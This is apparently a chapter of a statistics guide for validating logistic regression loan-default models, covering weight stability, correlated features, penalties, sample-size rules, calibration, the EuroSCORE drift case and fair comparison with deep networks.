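Refitting a logistic regression on the same loans normally gives the same weights, but fitting it on another 1,000 loans from the same population can give very different ones, because the new sample changes the loss function and can move its minimum far from the first. A validator who has approved the sign and size of each weight still has to check whether a new sample would change them.

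### Standard errors and the bootstrap

Suppose the loan model has the right form. At the true weights, the gradient of the loss is the sum of (p − y)x over the sampled borrowers. It averages zero across samples, but in any one sample chance gives it some value g. The loss is almost quadratic near its minimum, so the fitted weights differ from the true ones by about −H⁻¹g. For one borrower the variance of p − y is p(1 − p), so the covariance matrix of g is Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ, which is H itself. The covariance matrix of the fitted weights is therefore about

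H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹

The standard error of a weight is the square root of its entry on the diagonal of H⁻¹. Software prints it next to the weight, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the weight.

Suppose a lender fits the model to 1,000 loans with an average p(1 − p) of 0.065. If debt is standardised and uncorrelated with the other features, its diagonal entry in H is about 65, so the standard error of its weight is 1/√65, or 0.124. A weight of 0.6 then has a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.84. Halving the standard error would take four times as many loans. If the lender fits the model to two independent samples of this size, both weights contain this error, so they typically differ by 1.4 standard errors, or 0.18, and a weight of 0.45 in next year's model would be no cause for concern.

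The formula relies on a large sample, independent observations and a model of the right form. The bootstrap relies less on theory. The analyst draws 1,000 loans at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 in the data, so some loans appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The analyst then repeats every step that produced the model, including standardising the features, selecting them and choosing the penalty, and records each weight's value, sign and rank by absolute standardised size. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of a weight's values gives an interval, and the analyst can count how often its sign flipped and measure how far its rank moved. If some borrowers have several loans, the analyst should resample borrowers rather than loans, because loans to the same borrower aren't independent.

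Some analysts set cut-offs for these records. *Socio-ecological factors of health literacy and physical activity* called a feature stable if an L1 penalty kept it in at least 70% of 1,000 refits and its sign agreed in at least 90% of those. Such cut-offs are conventions, and correlated features can fail them even when they matter, because one can substitute for another. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* describes a case where every refit includes one of two features but each appears in only about half, so neither looks important on its own. The validator can catch this by counting the refits that include at least one of the pair.

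### Two features correlated at 0.95

Suppose the lender adds monthly repayments as a percentage of income, which has a correlation of 0.95 with debt. The variance inflation factor measures how much this overlap increases the variance of each weight. It is

1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features explain. Here R² is 0.95², or 0.9025, so the factor is 10.3 and the standard errors grow by its square root, 3.2. (In a logistic regression this is approximate, because H counts each loan in proportion to p(1 − p).) The standard error on debt rises from 0.124 to 0.40, and a weight of 0.3 has an interval from −0.48 to 1.08.

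The data still determine the sum of the two weights well, with a standard error of 0.126, but the standard error of their difference is 0.78. If both true weights are 0.3, one sample could easily give 0.7 for debt and −0.1 for repayments, and another could give the reverse. The table shows how penalties of strength 10 change these two fits, using the quadratic approximation to the loss. The last column is the standard deviation, across borrowers, of the difference between the two models' scores.

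| Penalty | Sample A: debt, repayments | Sample B: debt, repayments | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, −0.10 | −0.10, 0.70 | 0.25 |
| L2 | 0.38, 0.18 | 0.18, 0.38 | 0.06 |
| L1 | 0.45, 0 | 0, 0.45 | 0.14 |

The L2 penalty keeps 93% of the sum of the two weights but only 25% of their difference, so it pulls them together. The L1 penalty keeps only debt in sample A and only repayments in sample B. With these true weights, it would drop one of the two in more than half of all samples. Someone reading the weights would conclude from sample A that repayments don't matter, and from sample B that debt doesn't. The two L1 models still make similar predictions. A borrower with a default probability of 0.083 under one would typically have about 0.095 or 0.073 under the other.

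Splitting a weight can also mislead readers. The formula in *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* implies that if a lender records debt in five nearly identical ways, an L2 penalty gives each version about a fifth of the weight that a single version would get alone. A reader might then conclude that debt hardly matters.

In simulations with four features correlated at 0.8 and three independent ones, *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* reports median AUCs of 0.862 without a penalty, 0.868 with L1 and 0.872 with L2. The paper attributes at least part of the small gap between L1 and L2 to L1 choosing randomly among the correlated features.

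Real data show the same pattern. In *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, Okyere and Nyanney (2026) predicted whether breast tumours were malignant from 30 measurements of cell nuclei, many of them strongly correlated. They refitted each model on 1,000 bootstrap samples and called a feature stable if it stayed in the model in more than 70% of the samples.

| Penalty | AUC on held-out data | Stable features |
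|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.999 | 30 |
| L1 | 0.999 | 9 |
| Both combined | 0.999 | 22 |

The stable set under L1 included the worst value of the nuclei's radius but not the worst perimeter or area, which measure nearly the same thing. The combined penalty kept all three. The count of 30 for L2 is weak evidence of stability, because an L2 penalty almost never sets a weight to exactly zero. The study counted how often each feature stayed in the model, so a weight that changed sign from one refit to the next would still have counted as stable. It also chose the penalty strength once and kept it fixed, which probably understates how much the selection varies.

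### Why penalties and selection break the usual intervals

A penalty biases the fitted weights, usually towards zero, and the usual interval doesn't account for that bias. Suppose the true weights in the example are 0.6 for debt and 0 for repayments. With the L2 penalty, the fitted weights average 0.35 and 0.20, each with a standard deviation of 0.11 across samples. An interval around 0.35 runs from 0.13 to 0.57 and misses the true value. The bootstrap doesn't remove the bias, because every refit has a similar one. The validator should therefore describe a bootstrap interval as an estimate of how much the penalised weight would vary across samples.

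Selecting features causes the opposite bias. Suppose a feature has a true weight of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.124. An analyst who keeps only statistically significant features will keep this one only if its fitted weight is above 0.243 or below −0.243. Any weight that is kept is therefore at least 2.4 times the true weight in magnitude, and its confidence interval necessarily excludes zero. Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues (2020), in *Selection of variables for multivariable models*, warn that analysts often ignore the variability that selection adds. Repeating the selection in every bootstrap sample reveals this variability but doesn't correct the exaggerated weight. A lender with plenty of loans can avoid this exaggeration by selecting features on one half of the data and estimating their weights on the other, but the standard errors will be about 1.4 times as large.

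### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

The Rashomon set is the collection of models whose loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman's term "Rashomon effect", which describes the existence of many good explanations of the same data. Correlated features make this set wide. Moving the weights by d from the minimum raises the loss by about ½dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian of the loss at the minimum. If the lowest total loss is 240 and the best weights on debt and repayments are both 0.3, changing them to 0.6 and 0 adds only 0.29 to the loss (0.12%), while setting both to zero adds 11.4 (4.8%). The lender can conclude that good predictions need at least one of the two features, but not that they need debt specifically.

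Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, studied such sets for logistic regression. They measured a model's reliance on a feature by permutation importance, here the loss after shuffling the feature divided by the loss before, so 1 means no reliance. In a dataset on whether people accepted a coupon for a coffee shop, every model in the set relied on whether the person never drinks coffee, with values from 1.19 to 1.31. The values for whether the coupon expired within a day ran from 1.00 to 1.06, so some good models did not rely on it.

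Dong and Rudin then looked for the model that relied least on whether the person had no urgent place to go, because they considered this answer untrustworthy. The weight on that answer fell from 1.05 to 0.70, while the weight on driving with friends rose from 0.17 to 0.46. The total loss rose from 2,296 to 2,366, or 3%.

That 3% is small for prediction but large as statistical evidence. The model has eight fitted numbers, and their joint 95% confidence region normally extends only about 8 units of loss above the minimum, whereas this model is 70 above it. The survey asked each person about several situations, so the true region is somewhat wider. A confidence interval contains the weights that sampling error could explain, while a Rashomon set contains all those that would predict almost as well as the best fit. The width of a Rashomon set depends on the margin the analyst chooses, so a validator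 should ask for the margin along with the result.

Dong and Rudin also predicted reoffending among 7,214 defendants in Florida. They found some good models that ignored age, some that ignored race, and some that ignored gender, but few that ignored prior crimes. An analyst who fits one model to these data and finds a weight on race can't conclude that accurate prediction requires race. But if a court uses that model, the weight still affects its defendants.

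Even when a model is provably the best, it can be unclear which of two correlated features has the real effect. In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, Liu and Lodi (2026) built a solver that can prove it has found the best logistic regression with a given number of features. They tested it on simulated data with 1,000 observations and 1,000 features, ten of which had a true effect, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring features. Among the 1,000 near-optimal models they saved, feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, which had the true effect, and the two had similar importance.

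*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general limit on ranking features. If one good model relies more on debt and another relies more on repayments, a single ranking without ties must contradict one of them. The paper mainly considers models that change with the random seed, but a new sample can reverse the order in a logistic regression too.

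### When features are numerous

The standard errors above assume that observations greatly outnumber features. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations with 800 independent features and fitted unpenalised models. The fitted weights were centred on 1.499 times the true ones. In a related simulation, the weights on features with no effect had a standard deviation of 4.75, while the usual theory predicts 2.66. Tests of such a feature gave a p-value of 0.05 or less 10.8% of the time, about twice as often as they should.

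Exaggerated weights push predictions towards 0 and 1. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.499 turns a true probability of 0.10 into a prediction of 0.036, before accounting for noise in the weights. The factor depends on the number of features per observation and the strength of the signal. With 400 features instead of 800 and the same signal, it falls to 1.17. Sur and Candès estimate the signal strength by drawing smaller and smaller subsamples until the classes separate. This estimate gives the factor by which to divide the weights. Their theory assumes independent, normally distributed features, though it also held in simulations with features that count copies of a gene variant.

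### How many observations are enough?

An old rule requires at least ten events per feature, where events are the cases in the smaller outcome class. Under this rule, a lender with 80 defaults could consider up to eight features. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) reviewed three well-known simulation studies of the rule. One supported it, another found serious problems mainly between two and four events per feature, and the third found that problems could persist above ten.

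They then ran 465 scenarios of their own, with 10,000 datasets in each. On average, the weights were always too far from zero, and the bias depended on the total sample size, the number of features and the size of the true effect as well as on events per feature. In one group of scenarios, the average bias was 8.4% with 6 to 10 events per feature and 2.9% with 20 to 30. A penalty called Firth's correction cut the 8.4% to 0.4%. Much of the disagreement between the earlier studies came from how they handled separated datasets. In one scenario with a true weight of 1.39, the average error ranged from 0.19 to 41 depending on how the analysts detected and removed these datasets.

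Sur and Candès also reject the rule for models with many features. Their balanced simulations had only 2.5 or 5 events per feature, so the figures above don't test it directly, but their theory predicts some exaggeration at ten events per feature as well.

Analysts can also misapply the rule by counting only the features they keep. *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence* had 136 events and 23 candidate features, or 5.9 events per feature. It used the same patients to cut the list to five features, then reported 27.2 events per feature and described its sample as adequate. The count should include the 18 discarded features because they also had a chance to fit noise.

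Richard Riley and colleagues replaced the rule with calculations based on how much overfitting an analyst will accept. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* explains their first criterion, which uses a shrinkage factor S, the number by which to multiply all the weights to undo their expected exaggeration:

S = 1 − Q / LR

Q is the number of candidate weights before any selection, and LR is twice the fall in total loss when the features join a model that has only an intercept. The usual target is an S of at least 0.9. LR grows with the sample size n, and the Cox–Snell R², a measure of fit, equals 1 − e^(−LR/n). Substituting it and solving for n gives

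n = Q / [(S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)]

where R² is the value the analyst expects on new data. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* used these criteria to plan a model of adverse pregnancy outcomes with 118 candidate weights. The outcome affected 7.6% of deliveries, and the researchers assumed that the model would reach 20% of the highest possible R². At this prevalence the maximum is 0.416, so R² is 0.083. The logarithm is then −0.09676, and n is 118 / 0.009676, or 12,196 deliveries. About 927 of them would have the outcome, which is 7.9 events per weight.

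*Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* lists two further criteria and takes the largest of the three resulting sample sizes. One limits how much the training data overstates the model's fit, and the other requires a precise estimate of the overall risk. With the usual limit of 0.05 for each, they require only about 5,400 and 108 deliveries here, so the minimum remains 12,196. That is about 103 deliveries per candidate weight. At that rate, a lender with 1,000 loans and similar assumptions could consider nine features. Halving the assumed R² roughly doubles the required sample, so a validator should ask where the assumption came from.

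These criteria target average performance. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) points out that performance varies from sample to sample, so an analyst who meets the criteria may still have a low chance of getting a model close to the target. Riley's newer work, cited in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026), uses Fisher's information, the expected value of H, to plan for precise individual predictions. The variance of a borrower's score is xᵀH⁻¹x. Suppose for simplicity that H is 65 times the identity matrix. A borrower with average features and a predicted probability of 0.083 then has a 95% interval from 0.066 to 0.104. For a borrower two standard deviations from average on all three features, with a predicted probability of 0.5, the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.71. The analyst increases the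 planned sample until such intervals are narrow enough for the decision.

### What to report when the weights are unstable

If only the correlated features have unstable weights, the analyst can report them as a group. In the example, neither debt nor repayments has a weight with a clear sign, but raising both together by one standard deviation adds 0.6 to the log-odds, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.85. Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting ties within groups of correlated features. Someone who knows the subject should choose the groups before seeing the weights, since choosing them afterwards is another form of selection. To test whether the model needs a group, the analyst should remove all its features at once and refit, because if only one is removed, the others can compensate for it.

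If the weights' signs and ranks change throughout the model, the lender should report only the predictions, with each borrower's range across the bootstrap refits, and shouldn't offer the weights as explanations. If the predictions also vary widely, the lender probably needs more loans, fewer features or a stronger penalty.

Predictions that are stable for most borrowers can still be unstable for applicants whose features break the usual correlations. An applicant might have debt one standard deviation above average and repayments one standard deviation below, with every other feature average. The unpenalised model fitted to sample A gives this applicant a default probability of 0.17, and the one fitted to sample B gives 0.04. The lender can find such applicants by checking how far their features depart from the correlations in the training data, and refer them to a credit officer.

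## What the weights guarantee about behaviour and what must be tested on data

A validator can prove some facts about every prediction the loan model can make from its weights alone, including predictions for applicants unlike anyone in the training data. The validator still needs data to find out whether the predictions match what borrowers do.

### Direction and interactions

The weight on missed payments is 0.8, so one more missed payment raises the predicted risk of every possible applicant. Testing can't establish this as firmly, because a test covers only the applicants in it. Each missed payment adds exactly 0.8 to the log-odds whatever the applicant's other features are, so the features don't interact on that scale.

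Both facts depend on each quantity entering the model only once. If the analyst adds the product of missed payments and debt as a feature, and it gets a weight of −0.02, one more missed payment changes the log-odds by 0.8 − 0.02 × debt. This change is negative for anyone with debt above 40% of income, and it equals 0.8 only for borrowers with no debt. A validator should therefore ask for a list of all squares, products and other transformations before relying on the signs.

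### The largest effect of a bounded change

Applicants may misstate their figures, and clerks may mistype them. Suppose feature j can be wrong by at most εⱼ in either direction. An error of δⱼ changes the score by wⱼδⱼ, which is never more than |wⱼ|εⱼ, so the largest possible change in the log-odds is

Σ |wⱼ| εⱼ

The score changes by exactly this amount when every error is as large as allowed and pushes the score in the same direction, so no smaller bound is possible.

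If debt can be wrong by 10 percentage points and years in job by 1, the log-odds can change by at most 0.03 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4. Our applicant's log-odds of −0.7 can therefore range from −1.1 to −0.3, which keeps the predicted probability between about 0.25 and 0.43. If the lender rejects applicants at 0.5 or above, errors of this size can't change the decision for this applicant. Across all applicants, they can change the decision only for those with predicted probabilities between about 0.40 and 0.60, and they can't move anyone's probability by more than tanh(0.4/4), or about 0.10.

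An easily computed bound can still be large. Suppose two strongly correlated features have standardised weights of 3 and −2.9. Errors of 0.1 standard deviations in each can change the log-odds by 0.59 if they go in opposite directions, but by only 0.01 if they go in the same direction. The formula gives the worst case, so a validator who knows that the features always move together can use a smaller bound.

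### Proving the same bound for a deep network

For any input, each hidden unit in a ReLU network is either off, with an output of zero, or on. As long as no unit switches, the network's score is a weighted sum of the inputs and the formula above applies. But changing the inputs can switch units, so a proof has to cover every on-off pattern the allowed changes can produce. The earlier loan network, with 50 hidden units and three features, has at most 20,876 patterns if its units are ReLUs, which a computer can check quickly. Networks with several layers and thousands of inputs can have far too many to list.

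Verification software starts by enclosing each unit's output between straight lines, which gives a quick but loose bound on the network's output. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the software splits the problem into one case with a unit on and another with it off, and bounds each case separately. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off between handling large networks and being sure of reaching an answer.

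*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 time-limited problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A harder set of problems used six image classifiers that their developers had trained to make such proofs easier. The same program had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about whether small changes to an image could alter the classifier's answer. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them (5%), and on 14% for one of the classifiers.

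The software can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the program in fourth place. The bound for a logistic regression is simple enough to check with a calculator.

The competition also covered the direction of effects. One benchmark contained 50 monotonicity properties of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, and four programs found counterexamples to all 50. The organisers hadn't yet published a description of this benchmark, so it is unclear whether anyone expected the properties to hold. In another benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, the winner proved all 194 properties, some of which concerned monotonicity. A proof can therefore guarantee the direction of an effect in a network, but only for that network and the range of inputs the proof covers.

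### Curves and combinations that the weights miss

Suppose a third of the lender's borrowers have just started their job, a third have been in it for 10 years and a third for 20. Their default rates are 20%, 5% and 20%. A logistic regression with years in job as its only feature gives it a weight of exactly zero and predicts 15% for everyone. To confirm this, put those predictions into the gradient. The average of (p − y)x is proportional to

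(0.15 − 0.20) × 0 + (0.15 − 0.05) × 10 + (0.15 − 0.20) × 20 = 0

The loss is convex, so this fit is the minimum. The model gives the middle group three times its real risk, and someone reading the zero weight would conclude that time in a job is irrelevant. If the analyst adds the square of (years − 10) as a feature, that feature gets a weight of 0.0156 and the model fits all three groups exactly.

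The weight is zero only because the two ends balance. If most borrowers were new to their jobs or had been there for 10 years, the weight would be negative, as the lender expects. The model would then pass the sign check, even though it would predict the lowest risk for the 20-year group.

The effect of a combination of features can be missing from the weights in the same way. In the earlier example of two switches, where the outcome occurs when exactly one is on, both weights are zero and the model predicts 0.5 in every case. Adding the product of the two switches as a feature would fix this, but a reader couldn't tell that from the two zero weights.

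### Faults outside the weights

Wrong labels can leave the weights almost unchanged. Suppose the lender sells half of its defaulted loans to a debt collector, and its database records them as repaid. If defaults are rare and the lender chose the loans at random, the weights will be about right, but the intercept will be too low by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Every low predicted risk will be about half what it should be. Held-out loans contain the same mistake, so testing the model on them won't reveal it. To find it, someone has to compare a sample of labels with the original loan files.

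The software that supplies the features can also fail after the validator has approved the model. If it starts sending debt as a fraction instead of a percentage, our applicant's 40 becomes 0.4, and the predicted probability falls from 0.33 to 0.13. The lender can catch this by recalculating some live predictions from the original application forms.

A logistic regression also gives probabilities near 0 or 1 for inputs far outside its training data. An applicant with no missed payments, debt at 300% of income and 5 years in a job gets a default probability of 0.996. If nobody in the training data had debt above 100% of income, that number comes only from extending a straight line fitted to lower debts. The lender should record the range of each feature and send applicants outside it to a credit officer.

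Changes in the population and poor calibration are hard to see in the weights. A recession can raise everyone's risk while the model's weights stay the same. An overfitted model can have weights that are all 1.5 times too large, even though their signs and ranks are correct.

### Held-out loss, AUC and calibration

The first test is the log-loss on held-out data, which is the average cross-entropy per loan. If 8% of borrowers default, predicting 0.08 for everyone gives a baseline log-loss of 0.279, and a model with a higher log-loss than this does worse than a model with no features. The AUC on the same data measures how well the model ranks borrowers. It doesn't change if the analyst adds a constant to every score or multiplies every score by 1.5, so a model can have a good AUC and badly wrong probabilities.

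*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on 2 million British patients. The AUCs were 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk and would have led to many unnecessary treatments, despite its slightly higher AUC.

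To measure calibration, the analyst fits a second, very small logistic regression to the held-out data:

log-odds of the outcome = α + β × predicted log-odds

The calibration intercept is the value of α when β is fixed at 1. Its target is 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk on average. The analyst then fits α and β together to get the calibration slope, β, whose target is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, if all the weights are 1.5 times too large, the slope is about 0.67.

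α and the slope should be estimated in separate fits. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates both in one fit and treats a negative α as a sign of overestimated risk. This can mislead when the slope isn't 1. Suppose the prediction for an average borrower is correct, at log-odds of −2.4, and the slope is 0.67. The joint fit then gives an α of about −0.8, although the model doesn't overestimate that borrower's risk.

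A calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 don't guarantee good calibration, because predictions can be too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting observed frequencies against predicted risks as a smooth curve. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without. A lender with an 8% default rate would need about 2,500 held-out loans to get 200 defaults.

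### Residuals, splines and interactions

A residual is the outcome minus the predicted probability. The validator sorts the held-out loans by one feature, divides them into groups and averages the residuals in each group. In the job-tenure example, the averages are +0.05, −0.10 and +0.05, which shows the missing curve. With 300 loans in the middle group, the standard error of its average is about 0.02, so −0.10 is far too large to be noise.

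On the training data, the residuals of an unpenalised model can't have a straight-line trend against any of its features, because fitting sets the gradient of the loss to zero. They can still have a curved trend. On held-out data they can also have a straight-line trend, which suggests that the feature's weight is wrong for those borrowers.

Plots of one feature at a time would miss the two-switch example, where the residuals average zero whether a switch is on or off. The analyst therefore has to refit the model with extra terms. For curves, these can be splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly and entered as additional features. For interactions, they are products of features. If the extra terms lower the log-loss on held-out data, the simpler model was missing something. (Additive models, which fit a curve to every feature, are another remedy.)

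Searching for extra terms can produce false positives. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and if none of them interact, about nine or ten will still look significant at the 5% level. It is safer to ask a credit officer in advance which pairs could plausibly interact. Van Calster and colleagues advise considering extra terms only when the sample is large enough. If the analyst uses the held-out data to choose the terms, the final test needs fresh data.

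### Errors by subgroup

Errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 8% for both salaried and self-employed borrowers, but 4% of the salaried and 12% of the self-employed default. If the groups are equally large, the overall average prediction is still right. The validator should therefore compare predicted and observed rates within each group that matters to the decision.

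If a logistic regression is fitted without a penalty and includes an indicator for a group, its average predicted probability for that group equals the group's observed rate in the training data. This is because the gradient for the indicator's weight is the sum of p − y over the group, where p is the predicted probability and y is the outcome, and that sum is zero at the minimum of the loss. The match isn't guaranteed on new data or for groups without their own indicator, including combinations such as self-employed renters.

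Small groups can't support firm conclusions. If 4 of 50 borrowers default, the observed rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%. A report on subgroups should give the number of defaults in each, so that readers don't mistake a lack of evidence for good calibration.

### A plausible model that failed: EuroSCORE

Held-out data usually come from the same place and period as the training data, so the last test uses data from a later time or another site. EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die after heart surgery, is a well-documented example of a model that failed this test. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, EuroSCORE's developers used data on 14,781 patients from 128 centres in eight European countries, and added a logistic version in 2003.

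A validator who read the weights would have found little to object to. Nashef, one of the developers, published 18 of them, all positive and all on features that doctors would expect to raise the risk. The weight is 1.00 for previous heart surgery, 0.71 for an emergency operation, 1.09 for a severely weakened heart and 0.42 for a moderately weakened one. Age has a weight of 0.067 and, according to EuroSCORE's website, counts as 1 below 60 and rises by one point a year from 60. With an intercept of −4.79, a 70-year-old man with no other risk factors has a predicted risk of 1.8%, or 4.8% if he has had heart surgery before.

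*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that compared a model's predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Actual mortality fell over the decade while predicted mortality rose. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so the model still ranked patients well. The average mortality rates imply a calibration intercept no higher than about −0.3 at the start and −1.0 at the end.

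Other studies found the same problem in particular patient groups and at another site. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* used a national series from 2002 to 2016. *The European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation (EuroSCORE) is not appropriate* examined 237 patients with a narrowed aortic valve and a predicted risk above 20%. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* examined 2,296 patients at a Dutch centre.

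| Patients | Predicted mortality | Actual mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain and Ireland, start of period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Great Britain and Ireland, end of period | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| Aged 70 to 79, first year | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Aged 70 to 79, last year | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| Aged 80 or over, first year | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Aged 80 or over, last year | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Narrowed aortic valve, predicted risk above 20% | 38.7% | 11.4% |
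| Dutch centre, 2012 to 2014 | 10.7% (median) | 2.4% |

The predictions are averages, except at the Dutch centre. The danger is clearest for the aortic valve patients, because a surgeon who believed the predicted 38.7% risk might have refused to operate on people whose real risk was less than a third of that.

In Great Britain and Ireland, patients were getting older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised the model's predictions. Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, but the model had no feature for these improvements. Its weights never changed, so rereading them in 2011 would have revealed nothing new.

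### Adjusting the model and testing it again

If only the average prediction is wrong, the analyst can correct the intercept. If the calibration slope is wrong too, the analyst can rescale the weights, or re-estimate them all when the new dataset is large enough. Van Calster and colleagues describe a logistic regression for coronary artery disease developed on data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63, even though 44% of patients there had the disease, which alone might have suggested that it would underestimate risk. Re-estimating the weights improved its calibration.

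Testing a model at one new site isn't enough to establish how it will perform elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Overall, there were 0.65 deaths for every one predicted, but the researchers estimated that the ratio in a new group could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. Even if the weights are right, a model's AUC can fall at a new site because the patients there are more alike and therefore harder to rank. This accounted for about a third of the drop when 104 cardiovascular models were tested on new data and their median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64.

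Choosing a neural network doesn't prevent drift. The same paper describes models for predicting kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, built with logistic regression, neural networks and other methods on data from 2003. By 2012 all of them overestimated risk, although their AUCs stayed fairly stable at around 0.75.

Using a model can also change the outcomes that later tests rely on. If doctors give extra care to patients with high predicted risks and the care works, fewer of those patients die and the model appears to overestimate risk. A lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. It can test its rejections by accepting a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise turn down.

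## Comparing accuracy with deep networks when data are few

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past loans, 80 of which ended in default, and is considering replacing its logistic regression with a deep network. A network can represent curves and interactions that a weighted sum of features misses, but the lender has only 80 defaults to estimate them from. The network's predictions for new borrowers could therefore be more or less accurate than the logistic regression's.

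### Approximation error and estimation error

Even the true default probabilities have some log-loss, because a borrower with a 10% risk occasionally defaults. A fitted model's log-loss on new loans exceeds this minimum by the sum of its approximation error and its estimation error.

Approximation error arises when no setting of the model's parameters (its fitted numbers) gives the true probabilities. More data won't reduce it. In the earlier job-tenure example, with default rates of 20%, 5% and 20%, a straight line in years has a log-loss of 0.423 and the true probabilities have a log-loss of 0.400, so the approximation error is 0.023. Estimation error arises because the analyst fits the parameters to a limited sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

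A well-specified logistic regression is one whose log-odds have the right form, so it has no approximation error. If it has d parameters, counting the intercept, and the analyst fits it to n loans without a penalty, its expected excess log-loss per new loan is about

d / (2n)

The formula follows from two earlier results. The fitted weights vary around the true ones with covariance matrix H⁻¹, and an error of δ in the weights raises the total loss on n loans by about ½δᵀHδ. When features are uncorrelated, a weight whose diagonal entry in H is h has a variance of 1/h, so it adds ½ × h × 1/h = ½ to the total on average, whether or not its feature is useful. The d parameters together add d/2, even when features are correlated, because the average of δᵀHδ is still d. Compared with the true weights, the fitted model's total loss is about d/2 higher on n held-out loans and about d/2 lower on the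 training loans, so training and held-out log-loss should differ by about d/n.

The loan model has four parameters, so with 1,000 loans its expected excess log-loss is only 0.002. Suppose a larger model has 20 features, and leaving out their 190 pairwise products causes an approximation error of 0.010. The table gives the total excess log-loss with and without the products, using d/(2n) for the estimation error of both models.

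| Loans | 20 features (21 parameters) | 20 features and all products (211 parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.106 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Adding the products improves the predictions only above about 9,500 loans. With 1,000 loans, it makes them much worse, even though the interactions are real. The actual excess would probably be above 0.106, because the formula assumes that loans far outnumber parameters, and 211 parameters could come close to separating 80 defaults from the other loans. A penalty on the weights would reduce the excess.

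### Why parameter count doesn't predict how a network generalises

The formula d/(2n) for excess log-loss doesn't apply to a deep network. It assumes that a model has a single best setting of its parameters, which the sample determines well, and a network has no such setting. For a network with 13,451 parameters trained on 1,000 loans, the formula would give an excess log-loss of 6.7. Predicting 0.5 for every loan has a log-loss of 0.69, and networks of this size usually do far better than that.

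The training procedure also limits which functions the analyst gets. Training starts from small random weights, and analysts often add a penalty or stop when the loss on validation data begins to rise. Training therefore never reaches many of the functions the network could represent.

A penalty has a similar effect in logistic regression. In the earlier example of debt and repayments, an L2 penalty kept 93% of the sum of the two weights and 25% of their difference. Adding these shares gives an effective number of parameters of about 1.2 instead of 2. The raw count is even less informative for pretrained networks, because their developers fitted the parameters to other data before the lender supplied any loans.

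### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should have the same features. If the network also receives a borrower's bank transactions, its higher AUC may be due only to the information in those transactions. Extra training targets cause a similar problem, as they did for the best network in the pneumonia project.

The analyst should also put equal effort into tuning both models. For logistic regression, that means trying several penalties and adding splines or product terms where a credit officer expects curves or interactions. Tuning, scaling and filling in missing values should use only the training data.

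Records from the same independent unit should not appear in both the training and test sets. If a borrower has five loans, all five should go in the same set, because otherwise a flexible model can do well by recognising the borrower. A lender that plans to use the model next year should also test it on loans made after those in the training set.

Finally, the report should give an interval for the difference between the models. Suppose the lender tests both on 2,500 held-out loans with 200 defaults and gets an AUC of 0.76 for the regression and 0.78 for the network, each with a standard error of about 0.02. Because both models score the same loans, their errors partly cancel in the difference. If the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.8 across samples, the difference has a standard error of 0.013 and a 95% interval from about −0.005 to 0.045, so the network could be slightly worse or clearly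 better.

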